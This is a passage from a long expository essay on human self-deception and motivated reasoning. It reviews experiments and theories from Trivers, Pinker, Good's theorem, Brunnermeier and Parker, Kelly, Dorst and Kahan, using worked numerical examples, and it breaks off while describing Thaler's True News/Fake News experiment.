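Soldà and colleagues estimate that each extra question a person thought they had answered correctly raised the reviewers' guess of that person's score by 0.63 questions. To calculate this, they had to assume that the order of the tasks affected the essays only by changing people's confidence, which they call a restrictive assumption. It could easily be false. For example, someone who has just tried to estimate their score honestly may feel less free to exaggerate it in an essay.

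### Arguing for an assigned side

Debating competitions are a good place to study the effect of arguing, because they assign people to sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied 473 experienced debaters at four international competitions. When the debaters heard a motion, they estimated the probability that certain factual statements related to it were true. They then learned their side and had 15 minutes to prepare. Before the debate began, they gave their estimates again.

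After preparing, debaters who had to argue for the motion gave answers about 7 points more favourable to it than debaters who had to argue against it. Debaters were also more confident in their own side, though their measured attitudes hardly differed between the two sides. The effect on factual beliefs was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of exchanging arguments with the other side. It also persisted when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger, so the debaters probably weren't just saying what suited their role.

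*Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)* (Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed the data and confirmed the main result under several other statistical methods. It also compared the debaters' answers with those they had given before they knew which side they would argue. Debaters who argued for a motion had moved 9.3 points towards it. Those who argued against it had moved 1.5 points towards it rather than away from it, though this change was not statistically significant.

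Brunetti and colleagues infer that people persuade themselves when they argue for something but not when they argue against it. The same numbers would also result if preparing made everyone 5.4 points more favourable to the motion and each side also moved 3.9 points towards its own position. Distinguishing these explanations would require debaters who prepared without knowing their side.

It is also unclear how much a motive contributed. A debater who spends 15 minutes looking for arguments on one side ends up knowing more of them. Like Betty, they may forget to allow for having searched one-sidedly. The assignment would then explain the one-sided search, whether or not the debater wanted to believe anything.

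### Whether a hidden true belief would help

In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, the psychologist Pinker (2011) admires the theory but thinks people apply it too freely. In his view, self-deception requires two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one inaccurate, so merely having an inaccurate belief doesn't qualify. The part of the mind with the accurate representation must also control what the other part learns. The inaccurate representation impresses other people, while the accurate one keeps the person in touch with reality. Von Hippel and Trivers also divide the mind, for instance into conscious and unconscious memories, to explain how the same person can deceive and be deceived.

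But a hidden true belief would not make Jeff any more persuasive. If he simply believed that his opponent's policies were harmful, he would sound just as sincere and have nothing to hide. The hidden belief might even give him away. If Gur and Sackeim were right that their students' bodies reacted to voices the students unconsciously knew were their own, unconscious knowledge can still affect the body.

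The persuasion experiments measured a single private estimate, found that it was too high, and did not test for a hidden true belief. This result fits Pinker's view no better than it fits Mele's, which is that self-deceivers usually have no such belief.

In *Reflections on self-deception* (2011), von Hippel and Trivers replied to Pinker and the other commentators. They considered ten questions, including whether self-deception requires two representations, and concluded that none of them required major changes to the theory. They seem to be right about the question of two representations, because a speaker who checks only the flattering evidence, as the laboratory students did, can avoid the truth without storing it. The theory can therefore keep its claim about why people deceive themselves without assuming a divided mind.

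### Why people don't just lie

Pinker also argues that when it would help to act as if something were true, it is usually better to change the rule for acting than the belief. Suppose someone who checks a thermometer every day always dresses too warmly. They could make the thermometer read five degrees too high, or they could put on a sweater only at lower readings. If they tamper with the thermometer, they will also get other decisions wrong, such as whether to leave potted plants outside on a freezing night.

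Pinker uses this argument against the idea that people overrate their chances in order to motivate themselves, but he makes an exception for self-deception in front of an audience. Jeff's listeners respond to what he seems to believe, and he may not be able to sound confident just by deciding to. But the exception depends on how well listeners can spot lies. If they can't, Jeff would do better to keep his accurate belief and lie.

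Listeners do seem to be bad at spotting lies. In *Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), 100 students each recorded two 30-second videos, one about a real news story and one about a story they had made up. For each video, a student could earn $10 by convincing a viewer that the story was real. The 193 viewers, who could earn money by guessing correctly, believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones. At those rates, a true video earned on average only 40 cents more than a false one. A speaker who believed their own false story might gain even less than that, because some of the difference may have come from invented stories being less plausible, which sincerity would not change.

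These viewers were watching strangers and could not ask them any questions. Schwardmann and van der Weele suspect that laboratory studies underestimate how well spouses, recruiters and loan officers detect lies. That is plausible, and facts can also expose a lie long after the speech. Von Hippel and Trivers also considered the evidence on lie detection in their reply and did not change their minds. Self-deception could still save a speaker effort and give them a better excuse if listeners later found out the claim was false. But if listeners can tell so little from faces and voices, most of the benefit has to come from these other advantages.

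People do expect lies to be less convincing than the truth. The students expected viewers to believe 67% of their true videos and 51% of their false ones. In another experiment, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia let 276 students choose whether to make a true or a false video, with a false one paying twice as much. 81% chose to lie when they were paid whether or not anyone believed them, compared with 33% when they were paid only if a viewer believed them. If these students had the same expectations as the earlier ones, they would still have expected lying to pay about one and a half times as much on average, so a dislike of lying probably influenced them as well.

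Someone who thinks that only sincere people are convincing has a motive to believe what they are about to say, even if their listeners could be convinced without sincerity. This could explain why people deceive themselves before an interview, but not why the tendency evolved, because natural selection would favor self-deception on these grounds only if it actually helped people persuade others.

McKay and colleagues think von Hippel and Trivers overlook people's dislike of lying. If smooth deception is so valuable, they ask, why isn't everyone a psychopath? They suggest that people deceive themselves so they can mislead others and still think well of themselves. They quote a joke about the Victorian prime minister Gladstone, who always had a card up his sleeve but believed the Lord had put it there.

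Schwardmann and van der Weele's follow-up experiment tested a similar idea, that people become more confident in order to feel less guilty about lying, and found no evidence for it. But exaggerating a test score to a stranger may not make people feel very guilty, so the idea could still be right about more serious lies.

McKay and colleagues also doubt that self-deception reliably makes a speaker convincing. Very emphatic claims can make listeners suspicious, and the doctoral student who threw her drink at a friend may not have convinced her friends or herself.

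### Self-deception with no audience

Self-deception when alone is the hardest case for the theory that people deceive themselves in order to persuade others. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* gives the example of someone who has been playing the computer game Civilization all evening and knows it is time for bed. Although nobody else is there to persuade, they tell themselves that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that half an hour won't matter.

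The essay's other counterexample is people who insist they did nothing wrong when an apology would obviously be better received. Some cases do fit the theory, according to the essay. Someone who promises to collect their partner at six but stays for two hours in an interesting conversation will find it easier to defend their choice if they believe it was justified.

The essay itself explains motivated reasoning as a harmful side effect of a useful ability. Humans have an old, short-sighted way of choosing actions that feel good, and a newer ability to plan far ahead. The short-sighted process tries out thoughts until one, such as the thought about the natural stopping point, gets past the long-term planner. One commenter on the essay thinks even this explanation is more complicated than it needs to be, because a mind that searches for thoughts that seem good will sooner or later discover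 that it can avoid an unpleasant possibility by not thinking about it.

Defenders of Trivers could reply that a tendency can persist when someone is alone even if it evolved for persuading others. The late-night game would then be compatible with the theory, but nobody would have predicted it from the theory.

A better approach is to measure how much an audience adds to overconfidence. In Schwardmann and van der Weele's main experiment, people who did not know about the interviews were overconfident by 7.8 points, and expecting an interview added 4.2. In the follow-up, the figures were 4.4 and 6.4. Expecting an interview therefore accounted for about a third of the overconfidence among people who expected one in the main experiment, and about three-fifths in the follow-up. The rest need not all be self-deception, since people may misjudge how well others did. Some of it may also come from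 a habit of preparing to impress people that participants had before the experiment.

Trivers suggested in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* that self-deception may have several sources. If so, the example of the late-night player is consistent with his view and is a problem only for the stronger claim that people deceive themselves solely because it helps them deceive others.

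## What a false belief gains and what it costs in decisions

People who deceive themselves in private may still find it comforting, but they then have to make decisions based on a false belief. In an invented example, a woman has a 30% chance of having an illness. Treatment always works, but the money, time and side effects add up to a loss of 20. If she is ill and goes untreated, she loses 100.

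Skipping the treatment has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so she should have the treatment, which costs 20. Treatment is the better choice whenever the probability of illness is above 0.2. If wishful thinking lowers her credence from 0.3 to 0.25, she will still have the treatment, so her mistake changes nothing. If it lowers her credence to 0.1, she will estimate the expected cost of skipping the treatment at only 10 and skip it, which raises her true expected cost from 20 to 30.

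### Why free information should help

Now suppose she can first take a free, perfectly accurate test. She will pay for treatment only if she is ill, so her expected cost falls from 20 to 0.3 × 20 = 6. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who updates on it correctly and then chooses the best act.

The idea of the proof is that a person who has information can always ignore it. Without the test, the woman has to choose one act to cover both possible results. With the test, she can choose separately for each result, and she is free to choose the same act both times. If Cr(e) is her credence that the test will have result e, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of act a given that result, then

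Σ Cr(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ Cr(e) × EU(a | e)

The left side is the value of choosing after the test, and the right side is the value of choosing before it. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise people's total income after tax. The government will do at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each state as by choosing one for the whole country.

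An imperfect test helps less. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time, a positive result raises her credence to 0.63 and a negative result lowers it to 0.10. She will have the treatment only after a positive result, and her expected cost is 13.6. If the test is right only 60% of the time, even a negative result leaves her credence at 0.22, so she will have the treatment either way, and the test neither helps nor harms her. The theorem applies only to averages, so a particular result may still mislead her.

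### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

Good assumed that the person will handle the information correctly, but self-deceivers may not. Suppose the woman would read any result of the 80% test as good news. Her credence will then fall to about 0.1 whatever the result, and she will skip the treatment. Her expected cost is 30 with the test and 20 without it, so she is better off not being tested. Ahmed and Salow credit John Geanakoplos with showing that wishful thinking, forgetfulness and similar faults can make the theorem fail.

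They also argue that free information can harm someone who has none of these faults. Their example is a clock with no marks on its face and a single hand that can point in 60 directions. People can see where the hand is pointing only to within one position, so if it points to 53, they learn only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. They can bet that the number is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1. Before looking, they give each bet a 50% chance of winning, so they should buy neither. After looking, they will be 67% confident that the number is even, because two of the three remaining positions are even, and will pay 60 cents for a bet that is certain to lose. If the hand points to an even number, they will instead buy the losing bet on odd.

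Good's proof assumes that people know exactly what they have learned. Here they can't, because anyone who knew they had narrowed the number to 52, 53 or 54 could work out that it was 53. Whether perception ever works like this is controversial. Ahmed and Salow consider the objection that people would put most of their credence on the middle position, in which case looking would help them.

Information can also change the value of the options. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. They prefer the novel for its suspense, but finding out who the villain is would spoil it, so they sensibly choose without finding out. One could reply that the theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when the person sees no downside to getting the information.

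Schwarz has another case that this reply does not cover. A psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person would pick with no information, and puts $1 in that box. A friend who saw this offers the person a note that names the right box and is 90% reliable. If the psychologist predicts perfectly, someone who doesn't read the note gets the full dollar, while someone who reads it will follow it and get 90 cents on average. So a causal decision theorist should refuse to read it.

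Of these cases, the spoiled novel is the most like ordinary self-deception, because bad medical news can also hurt the person who learns it.

### Counting the comfort

Anticipatory utility is the pleasure or dread people feel now about what they expect to happen later. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), the economists Brunnermeier and Parker work out which beliefs would make people happiest if such feelings count as part of well-being.

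Suppose the woman has to wait for her treatment, and that dread lowers her welfare by 10 times her credence that she is ill. With an accurate credence of 0.3, dread lowers her welfare by 3. A credence of 0.25 would reduce that loss by 0.5 without changing her choice, so she would be better off being wrong. A credence of 0.1 would reduce it by 2, but she would no longer choose treatment, which would lower her welfare by 10. She does best with a credence just above 0.2.

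Mistakes are rarely free in this way, because people often form a belief before they know what will depend on it. Suppose the woman doesn't yet know the price of the treatment, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. When she finds out, she will have the treatment if the price is less than 100 times her credence. Lowering her credence by an amount s now has an expected cost of 50 × s²:

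| Her credence | Dread avoided | Expected cost of worse choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

Doubling the error doubles the comfort but quadruples the loss from worse decisions. A small error changes her choice only if the price falls in a narrow range, and within that range the two options are almost equally good. Brunnermeier and Parker therefore say that a small optimistic bias typically brings a first-order gain in comfort and only a second-order loss. With these numbers, a credence of 0.2 is best.

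But the best error in their model can be large. They measure well-being as the average of how people feel over time, and they count anticipation as much as experience. Consider the example with the fixed price of 20 over two periods, one in which the woman anticipates the outcome and one in which she experiences it. If her credence is accurate, she expects to lose 20 and does lose 20. If she is certain that she is healthy, she expects to lose nothing, skips the treatment and then loses 30 on average. Her average loss over the two periods is then 15 instead of 20, so by this measure she is better off in complete denial.

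Brunnermeier and Parker get a similar result for investors, who may buy an asset that loses money on average if it resembles a lottery ticket, because they expect to lose only a little and can hope for a large gain. Denial is better for the woman only if anticipation counts for more than a third of her well-being. Someone who thinks that an hour of illness matters far more than an hour of hope should not give anticipation that much weight.

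In this model, comfort is the only benefit of optimism, and a false belief makes people worse off whenever it changes what they do. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that a false belief makes people more persuasive or, as in a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, keeps them from giving up.

### Choosing not to know

On these numbers, dread gives the woman no reason to avoid the test. A perfect test would leave her dread at 10 with a probability of 0.3 and at 0 with a probability of 0.7, which averages to 3, the same as before. If she had talked herself down to a credence of 0.21, the test would raise her average dread from 2.1 to 3, but it would still save her 14 in other costs.

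If nobody could treat the illness, the test would not help her, and she would have a reason to avoid it to keep her optimism. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, cite a study of people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease that doctors could not cure. These people were optimistic before being tested and reluctant to take the test. Engelmann and colleagues point out that such data don't make it clear whether wishful thinking caused the optimism.

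People can also have a reason to avoid good news. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, analyse people whose preferences change over time, so they can't rely on themselves to carry out their plans. Suppose a man would get pleasure worth 5 from drinking tomorrow, but drinking would later cause him harm of 40 if he is susceptible to liver disease. He thinks there is a 30% chance that he is susceptible, so the expected harm is 12 and he would rather not drink. Tomorrow he will give later harms only half their weight, but half of 12 is still more than 5, so he will abstain.

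Now someone offers him a free test that is equally likely to raise the chance to 40% or lower it to 20%. If it rises, he will abstain, as he would have without the test. If it falls, the expected harm will be 8, which is still more than the pleasure is worth, but tomorrow he will count it as 4 and drink. From today's point of view, the test can only make things worse, by 1.5 on average. Good's theorem does not apply because his preferences when he acts on the information tomorrow will differ from his preferences today, when he decides whether to get it.

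Carrillo and Mariotti show that when people in their model stop learning for this reason, they are better off at every stage than if they learned everything. The drinker's credence of 0.3 is correct given his evidence, and he knows he hasn't taken the test, so he isn't deceiving himself either.

Ignorance can also let people indulge now in ways that harm them later. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58% of people chose to ignore free information about calories, which led those at risk to eat significantly more. Some may just not have cared about calories, but the paper's explanation is that people who would feel guilty about overeating use ignorance as an excuse.

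### Experiments on anxiety and wishful thinking

Engelmann and colleagues tested whether anxiety changes what people believe even when accuracy pays. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand which tilt was dangerous. If that tilt appeared, they had a one-in-three chance of getting a mild electric shock within eight seconds. Their answers could not affect the shock, but accurate answers improved their chance of winning up to €20. They correctly identified 72.3% of the safe tilts and 68.6% of the dangerous ones.

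In three online experiments with 1,054 people, the threat was losing money. Across all four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1% of the safe patterns and 69.8% of the dangerous ones, and the difference was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart.

If people weighed the comfort of a false belief against the money it could lose them, a bigger reward for accuracy should have reduced this difference. Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker (2016) make a similar prediction in *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs* about how long people expect tasks to take. But in their first three experiments, Engelmann and colleagues found that bigger bonuses did not reduce wishful thinking, even when the larger bonus was 200 times the smaller one. People did notice the money, since they took longer to answer and said they concentrated more when the bonus was larger.

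The bonus seemed to help only in the fourth experiment, where people had up to 40 seconds to decide whether an array of 100 dots contained more red or more blue ones. A bigger bonus reduced wishful thinking among those who said they sometimes counted the dots. Engelmann and colleagues infer that money reduces wishful thinking by getting people to collect clearer evidence, which leaves less room for self-deception. They suggest that people can deceive themselves without effort up to a limit set by how ambiguous the evidence is, but cannot go beyond it. On that view, the woman's credence would depend on how vague her symptoms are, not on how much she stands to lose by skipping treatment.

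Football fans also seem insensitive to the cost of being wrong. Simmons and Massey (2012) asked whether fans believe their optimistic predictions or make them out of loyalty because it costs them nothing. According to Engelmann and colleagues, paying fans up to $50 for accuracy did not correct their optimism about their own team.

Engelmann and colleagues estimate the cost of wishful thinking from the experiment in which it was strongest. With £8 at stake, people correctly identified 60.3% of the dangerous patterns, compared with 71.2% of patterns in rounds where they had nothing to lose. The difference is worth about 87 pence, but that figure covers only the rounds in which the bias hurt them. When the safe pattern appeared, the same bias made them more accurate, and the threat of a loss did not reduce their average accuracy across all rounds. For the woman in the medical example, the gains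 would not offset the losses, because she loses 80 by wrongly skipping the treatment and only 20 by wrongly having it.

A fifth experiment, with 600 people, compared losses with gains. When people could lose money, they were about 14 percentage points more accurate on safe patterns than on dangerous ones. When the same outcomes were described as gains, they were about 5 points less accurate on the patterns that would win them money than on the others. Fear therefore seems to distort belief more than hope does. But people in the gains group may also have been hedging, by choosing the answer that would earn them the bonus if they missed the gain.

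None of these results shows that wishful thinking made anyone feel better. People who reported more anxiety did slightly more wishful thinking, perhaps because they had more reason to.

### Positive illusions

According to *Adaptive value of positive illusions*, most psychologists thought until the 1970s that people had to see themselves accurately to be happy and successful. In 1988 Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that most mentally healthy people have positive illusions, meaning that they rate themselves too highly, exaggerate their control over events and are unrealistically optimistic about the future. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* separates their argument into two claims: that people's flattering views of themselves are inaccurate, and that the inaccuracy contributes to their well-being.

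Decent evidence supports the first claim. Most people rate themselves above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and driving ability. *Seeing the self through rose-colored glasses* cites research in which people were willing to bet money on such ratings, which suggests that they believed them.

The second claim is much harder to establish. *Self‐enhancement and physical health* describes a meta-analysis by Dufner and colleagues of how self-enhancement, an overly positive view of oneself, relates to psychological health. The correlation was 0.18 when researchers measured self-enhancement by self-evaluations and 0.12 when they used peer evaluations. Even at the higher correlation, self-enhancement accounts for only about 3% of the differences in psychological health between people.

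The illusions also may not cause even this much. People who rate themselves highly may have real strengths that make their lives go better, or they may answer all questionnaires generously. For example, *Toward an explanation of cultural differences in subjective well-being* found that people who rated their personalities more positively were also more satisfied with their lives, but both measures were self-reports. The causation may even run the other way, since *Optimism, Agency, and Success* cites evidence that positive illusions can decrease after illness, abuse or trauma. A better test would compare people with the same abilities and prospects but different opinions of them.

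Some evidence suggests that flattering beliefs can cost people money. In experiments that Chance, Norton, Gino and Ariely published in 2011, students who had been able to cheat on one test expected to do well on a second test without cheating, but scored far lower than they expected. *Downsides of being a convincing liar* (Mind Hacks, 2015) reports that when the researchers paid for accurate predictions, these students earned 20% less than the others. The same four researchers later found that such students overestimated themselves, but this was not an independent replication. Journals have also retracted other work by two of them, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, so the 20% figure should carry little weight until other researchers reproduce it.

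### Choosing how much to deceive oneself

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* that people can't rationally choose the right amount of self-deception, even if a little would make them better off. To choose well, they would first need to know how the bias would affect them. They would then have to forget what they had learned, and forget having forgotten it. As he puts it, "You can't know the consequences of being biased, until you have already debiased yourself." People who stay biased without working out the consequences are choosing blindly. His example is an overconfident driver who doesn't wear a seat belt. The driver may avoid worry for years, until a crash does more harm than all that worry would have.

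The woman faces the same difficulty. Lowering her credence by 0.05 is harmless if the accurate figure is 0.3, but if it were 0.24, the same error would lead her to stop treatment. She therefore has to know the accurate figure to know how large an error is safe, and once she knows it, she can't just decide to believe something else. She might change her belief indirectly, like the atheist who set out to acquire a belief in God, but then she would no longer have the accurate figure when her circumstances changed. If the price of treatment rose to 27, for example, it would still be worth having at a credence of 0.3, but she would refuse it at 0.25.

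The objection is weaker against strategic ignorance. The drinker needs to know only the possible results, not his own, to work out that he is better off without the test. He can then skip it without having to forget anything.

Brunnermeier and Parker avoid the objection differently, because nobody in their model chooses to be biased. They describe the process that sets people's beliefs as hard-wired and subconscious. They suggest that someone may at first think a paper will be easy to write, then examine that belief more carefully when more depends on it. Natural selection could have produced such a process. They argue that it need not have eliminated optimists, because people whose bias responds to how harmful mistakes would be are harder to exploit than people with a fixed bias, and because happiness is linked to better health.

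Self-deception could benefit people who never chose it, but their biases may still be larger or smaller than is best for them. Natural selection favours whatever helps people reproduce, which need not be what makes them happiest. In experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, people's bias also did not shrink when mistakes cost more, unless they could get better evidence by making an effort.

Habit could set the amount of self-deception only if people learned from the losses it causes, and often they wouldn't. Suppose the woman lowers her credence to 0.1 whenever she faces a decision like this one. Seven times out of ten she will turn out to be healthy, having saved 20 and avoided some dread. Most of her experience will therefore encourage the habit, even though it leaves her 10 worse off per decision on average.

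## Telling motivated reasoning from ordinary updating

A woman who dismisses a worrying test result may be deceiving herself, or she may have had good reason beforehand to think she was healthy. Sceptics argue that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning fits both explanations, because unbiased people with different prior beliefs would also react differently to the same news.

### What prior beliefs can explain

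Suppose Anna and Ben read a report by a source they know nothing about. Each thinks the source is equally likely to be right 80% of the time or to be no better than a coin flip. The source denies a claim, p. Anna's credence in p is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.1.

Anna would expect an accurate source to deny p with a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and a coin-flipper to deny it with a probability of 0.5. Her credence that the source is accurate should therefore fall to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5), or 0.34. Ben would expect an accurate source to deny p with a probability of 0.74, so his trust should rise to 0.60. Neither has made a mistake. If the source had affirmed p, Anna's trust would have risen to 0.60 too. An experimenter who asked her to rate sources would find her trust about 25 percentage points higher for those that agreed with her, and might wrongly conclude that she was protecting a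 cherished belief.

The difference in trust can also affect their beliefs about other subjects. If the source now denies an unrelated claim that both thought 50% likely, Anna's credence in it should fall to 40% and Ben's to 32%.

But different priors don't justify every response to the evidence. For both readers, the first denial is about 1.9 times as probable if p is false as if p is true, so Anna's probability for p should fall from 0.9 to 0.83, and Ben's from 0.1 to 0.06. If another source of the same kind then affirms p, the two reports cancel out, and both readers should return to their original probabilities.

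In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly discusses a well-known study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the view that capital punishment deters murder read the same mixed set of studies. Each side tended to become more confident in its original view.

Even this could come from a simple arithmetic mistake rather than a motive. Anna trusts the hostile source less because of its report. If she then uses that lower trust to discount the same report, she counts her prior belief twice. She treats the hostile report as 60% accurate and the friendly one as 68% accurate, and ends up at 0.93 instead of 0.9. Ben, making the same mistake, ends up at 0.07.

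### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

Kelly explains the capital punishment results differently. The participants examined the studies that contradicted their views more closely than the others, and many of the faults they found were real.

Kelly argues that it can be reasonable to examine an argument more closely because you doubt its conclusion. He imagines Socrates giving Cebes an argument that people have immortal souls, which Cebes does not believe. Cebes might reason that the conclusion is false, so the argument must have a flaw somewhere, and leave it at that. Kelly thinks this is usually unreasonable, because someone who reasons this way will believe whichever side they happen to hear first. But Cebes's suspicion might instead lead him to examine the argument closely and find an equivocation he would otherwise have missed. He now rejects the argument because of the equivocation,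 which would be just as good a reason for someone who had wanted to believe the conclusion.

Kelly extends this to desires. The philosopher Robert Nozick openly wanted to show that people have knowledge and free will, and looked for flaws in arguments to the contrary. If he found a real flaw, it was a flaw whatever his motive for looking. By the same reasoning, Don's mistake was to overrate what he had found. If his hope had led him to a paragraph that the referees had really misread, he could have discounted the objections based on it.

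People also look harder for other explanations of unwelcome facts. Suppose a state with capital punishment has fewer murders than its neighbour without it. Someone who believes in deterrence may take this as confirmation and stop there, while a sceptic may think of another plausible cause. They have the same data, but the sceptic also knows of a rival explanation that weakens the support for deterrence. Kelly thinks both may then be reasonable in drawing different conclusions.

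He does not think this holds for people who know they are examining the evidence unevenly. Suppose a woman reads ten studies on each side of a question, and five on each side are flawed. She reads the opposing studies carefully and finds all five flawed ones, but she skims the supporting studies and finds only one. That leaves nine studies for her view and five against. If she does not realize that she skimmed, she may reasonably feel that the evidence confirms her view. But if she knows that she did, and has no reason to think the supporting studies were better, she should expect about four of the remaining nine to be flawed and treat the evidence as roughly even.

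In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) disagrees with Kelly about this last step. He argues that people can know they are searching one-sidedly, foresee which way the search will shift their beliefs, and still be rational at each step.

On the standard Bayesian view this is impossible, as one of Dorst's own examples shows. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows Haley a string of letters with gaps. If the coin landed heads, some word completes the string, and if it landed tails, none does. Suppose that when there is a word, she finds it half the time. She then has a 1/4 chance of finding a word and becoming certain of heads. If she finds none, her credence in heads should fall to 1/3. Her average credence after the search is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as before, so she can't expect the search to raise or lower her credence on average.

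Dorst thinks that failing to find a word is more ambiguous than this. When there is a word, the letters in front of Haley support a higher credence in heads than when there isn't, even if she can't see why. In his model, her credence after an unsuccessful search should be 2/3 if there is a word and 1/3 if there isn't, and she can't be sure which of these is right. The average is now

1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 7/12

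or about 0.58. Each search should make her more accurate about that coin. But after many searches, she will be almost certain that more than half of the coins landed heads, as she could have predicted at the start.

Dorst argues that someone who finds a flaw in a study knows how to interpret it, but someone who finds none is left wondering whether they missed one. He says people are better at finding flaws in arguments they disagree with, so a person who cares only about accuracy has a reason to scrutinise those. In his simulations, two groups that always examined whichever study they expected to learn most from still grew further apart in their beliefs. He concedes that people choosing a lifelong policy would expect to be more accurate if they scrutinised both sides equally.

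Haley does seem able to correct her estimate. If she finds words in 25 of 100 strings, and knows that she usually finds about half the words that are there, she should conclude that about 50 coins landed heads. In reply to a related objection, Dorst argues that she can't correct her credences without assuming that she formed them rationally. But her count doesn't depend on how confident she was about the other 75 strings. His argument works better for people who have forgotten most of the evidence behind an opinion and so can't make such a count, which is probably the usual situation in politics.

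Both philosophers show that a one-sided search can be reasonable. But a wish can start such a search as easily as a prior belief can, so motives may still matter.

### Studies of political partisans

Many studies of motivated reasoning ask supporters of rival parties to judge the same evidence. Typically, experimenters randomly choose whether a fictitious study supports or opposes a policy such as gun control, and partisans rate the study more highly when it suits their side. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that such designs often can't show that a political motive caused the difference. Randomizing the study's conclusion doesn't separate people's desires from their priors, so Anna's 25-point gap would appear in such an experiment. James Druckman and Mary McGrath had made a similar criticism of research on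 motivated reasoning about climate change.

One remedy is to measure beliefs and preferences separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an experiment by Celniker and Ditto in which people said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, some knowing its results and others not. Both beliefs and preferences contributed to the bias in their judgments. Measuring both is better than inferring a motive from party membership, but it doesn't fully separate them, since people may say a policy works because they like it, or like it because they think it works.

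The best-known experiment in this field seemed to show that intelligence makes motivated reasoning worse. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) asked people to interpret numerical results. They told some people that the results came from a study of a new treatment for skin rashes, and others that they came from a study of a ban on guns. Such results can be easy to misread. In an invented example, if 200 of 260 treated patients improve and 90 of 100 untreated patients do, more treated patients have improved, but the treatment looks harmful because their rate of improvement is lower (77% versus 90%).

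People who were good with numbers did substantially better than others on the skin-rash version. On the gun version, answers were less accurate and split along political lines. The split was largest among the most numerate people, though it should have been smallest among them if it came from poor understanding. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people used their ability selectively, to reach the answer that suited their political side.

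Even if this pattern is real, it might arise without motivated reasoning. Anyone has reason to recheck a surprising result, but only people who are good with numbers will find the mistake. Numerate partisans could therefore differ most because their different priors lead them to recheck different results.

But the pattern itself may not be real. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* found motivated reasoning in general, but no sign that numerate people did more of it. In correspondence published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that researchers should not call a study a failed replication when its design, size, and participants' range of numeracy and ideology all differ from the original's. That was a fair complaint about a single study, but later studies also did not find the effect. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several, including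 *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, and *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), by Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand. The 2023 study was designed with criticisms of earlier replications in mind and used a large sample chosen to represent the US population.

Given the failed replications, Kahan's result shouldn't be treated as established. The failures are much weaker evidence against political bias itself, because it can be just as strong in people who are bad with numbers.

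### Good news and bad news

Economists have tried to avoid the problem of priors by giving people news of known reliability. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that he scored in the top half on an intelligence test. He then gets news that is right 75% of the time. By Bayes' rule, good news should raise his estimate to 75% and bad news should lower it to 25%. If he goes to 65% after good news but only to 40% after bad news, he has reacted too little to both, and less to the bad news. His prior can't explain the difference, because the calculation already takes his prior into account.

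The results of such experiments conflict. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) lists three papers that found people update more on good news than on bad, including those by Eil and Rao and by Möbius and colleagues, and five that found no evidence of this, including one by Coutts. The methods differ too. Eil and Rao asked many questions to measure people's whole range of beliefs before and after the news, while Möbius and colleagues used a question with only two possible answers.

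Thaler thinks these designs have trouble detecting a motive because people underreact so much to news of any kind. In the example, the man falls short of Bayes' rule by 10 points after good news and by 15 after bad news, so the effect of the motive is a 5-point difference between two larger errors, which a small experiment could easily miss. Underreaction would therefore explain the negative results, but it doesn't show that the positive ones are right.

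Hutmacher and colleagues report a further dispute over whether asymmetric updating is a statistical artefact of the design of some experiments. They also describe a proposal that desires affect how people select and interpret evidence before updating, but not the updating itself. If so, desires should have almost no effect when people receive a signal of known reliability, because it leaves them little to select or interpret. Thaler's observation that the evidence is more consistent for motivated memory and for avoiding information fits this proposal. So do Mele's examples of Beth and Betty, who go wrong in choosing what to look at.

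### A message that should change nobody's mind

Thaler designed an experiment in which people should not update at all, whatever their priors. In one question, he told people that the American murder rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked what it was in 2016. They gave the median of their beliefs, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then saw a message saying that the answer was either greater or less than their guess. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong, and they estimated how likely it was to have come from True News.

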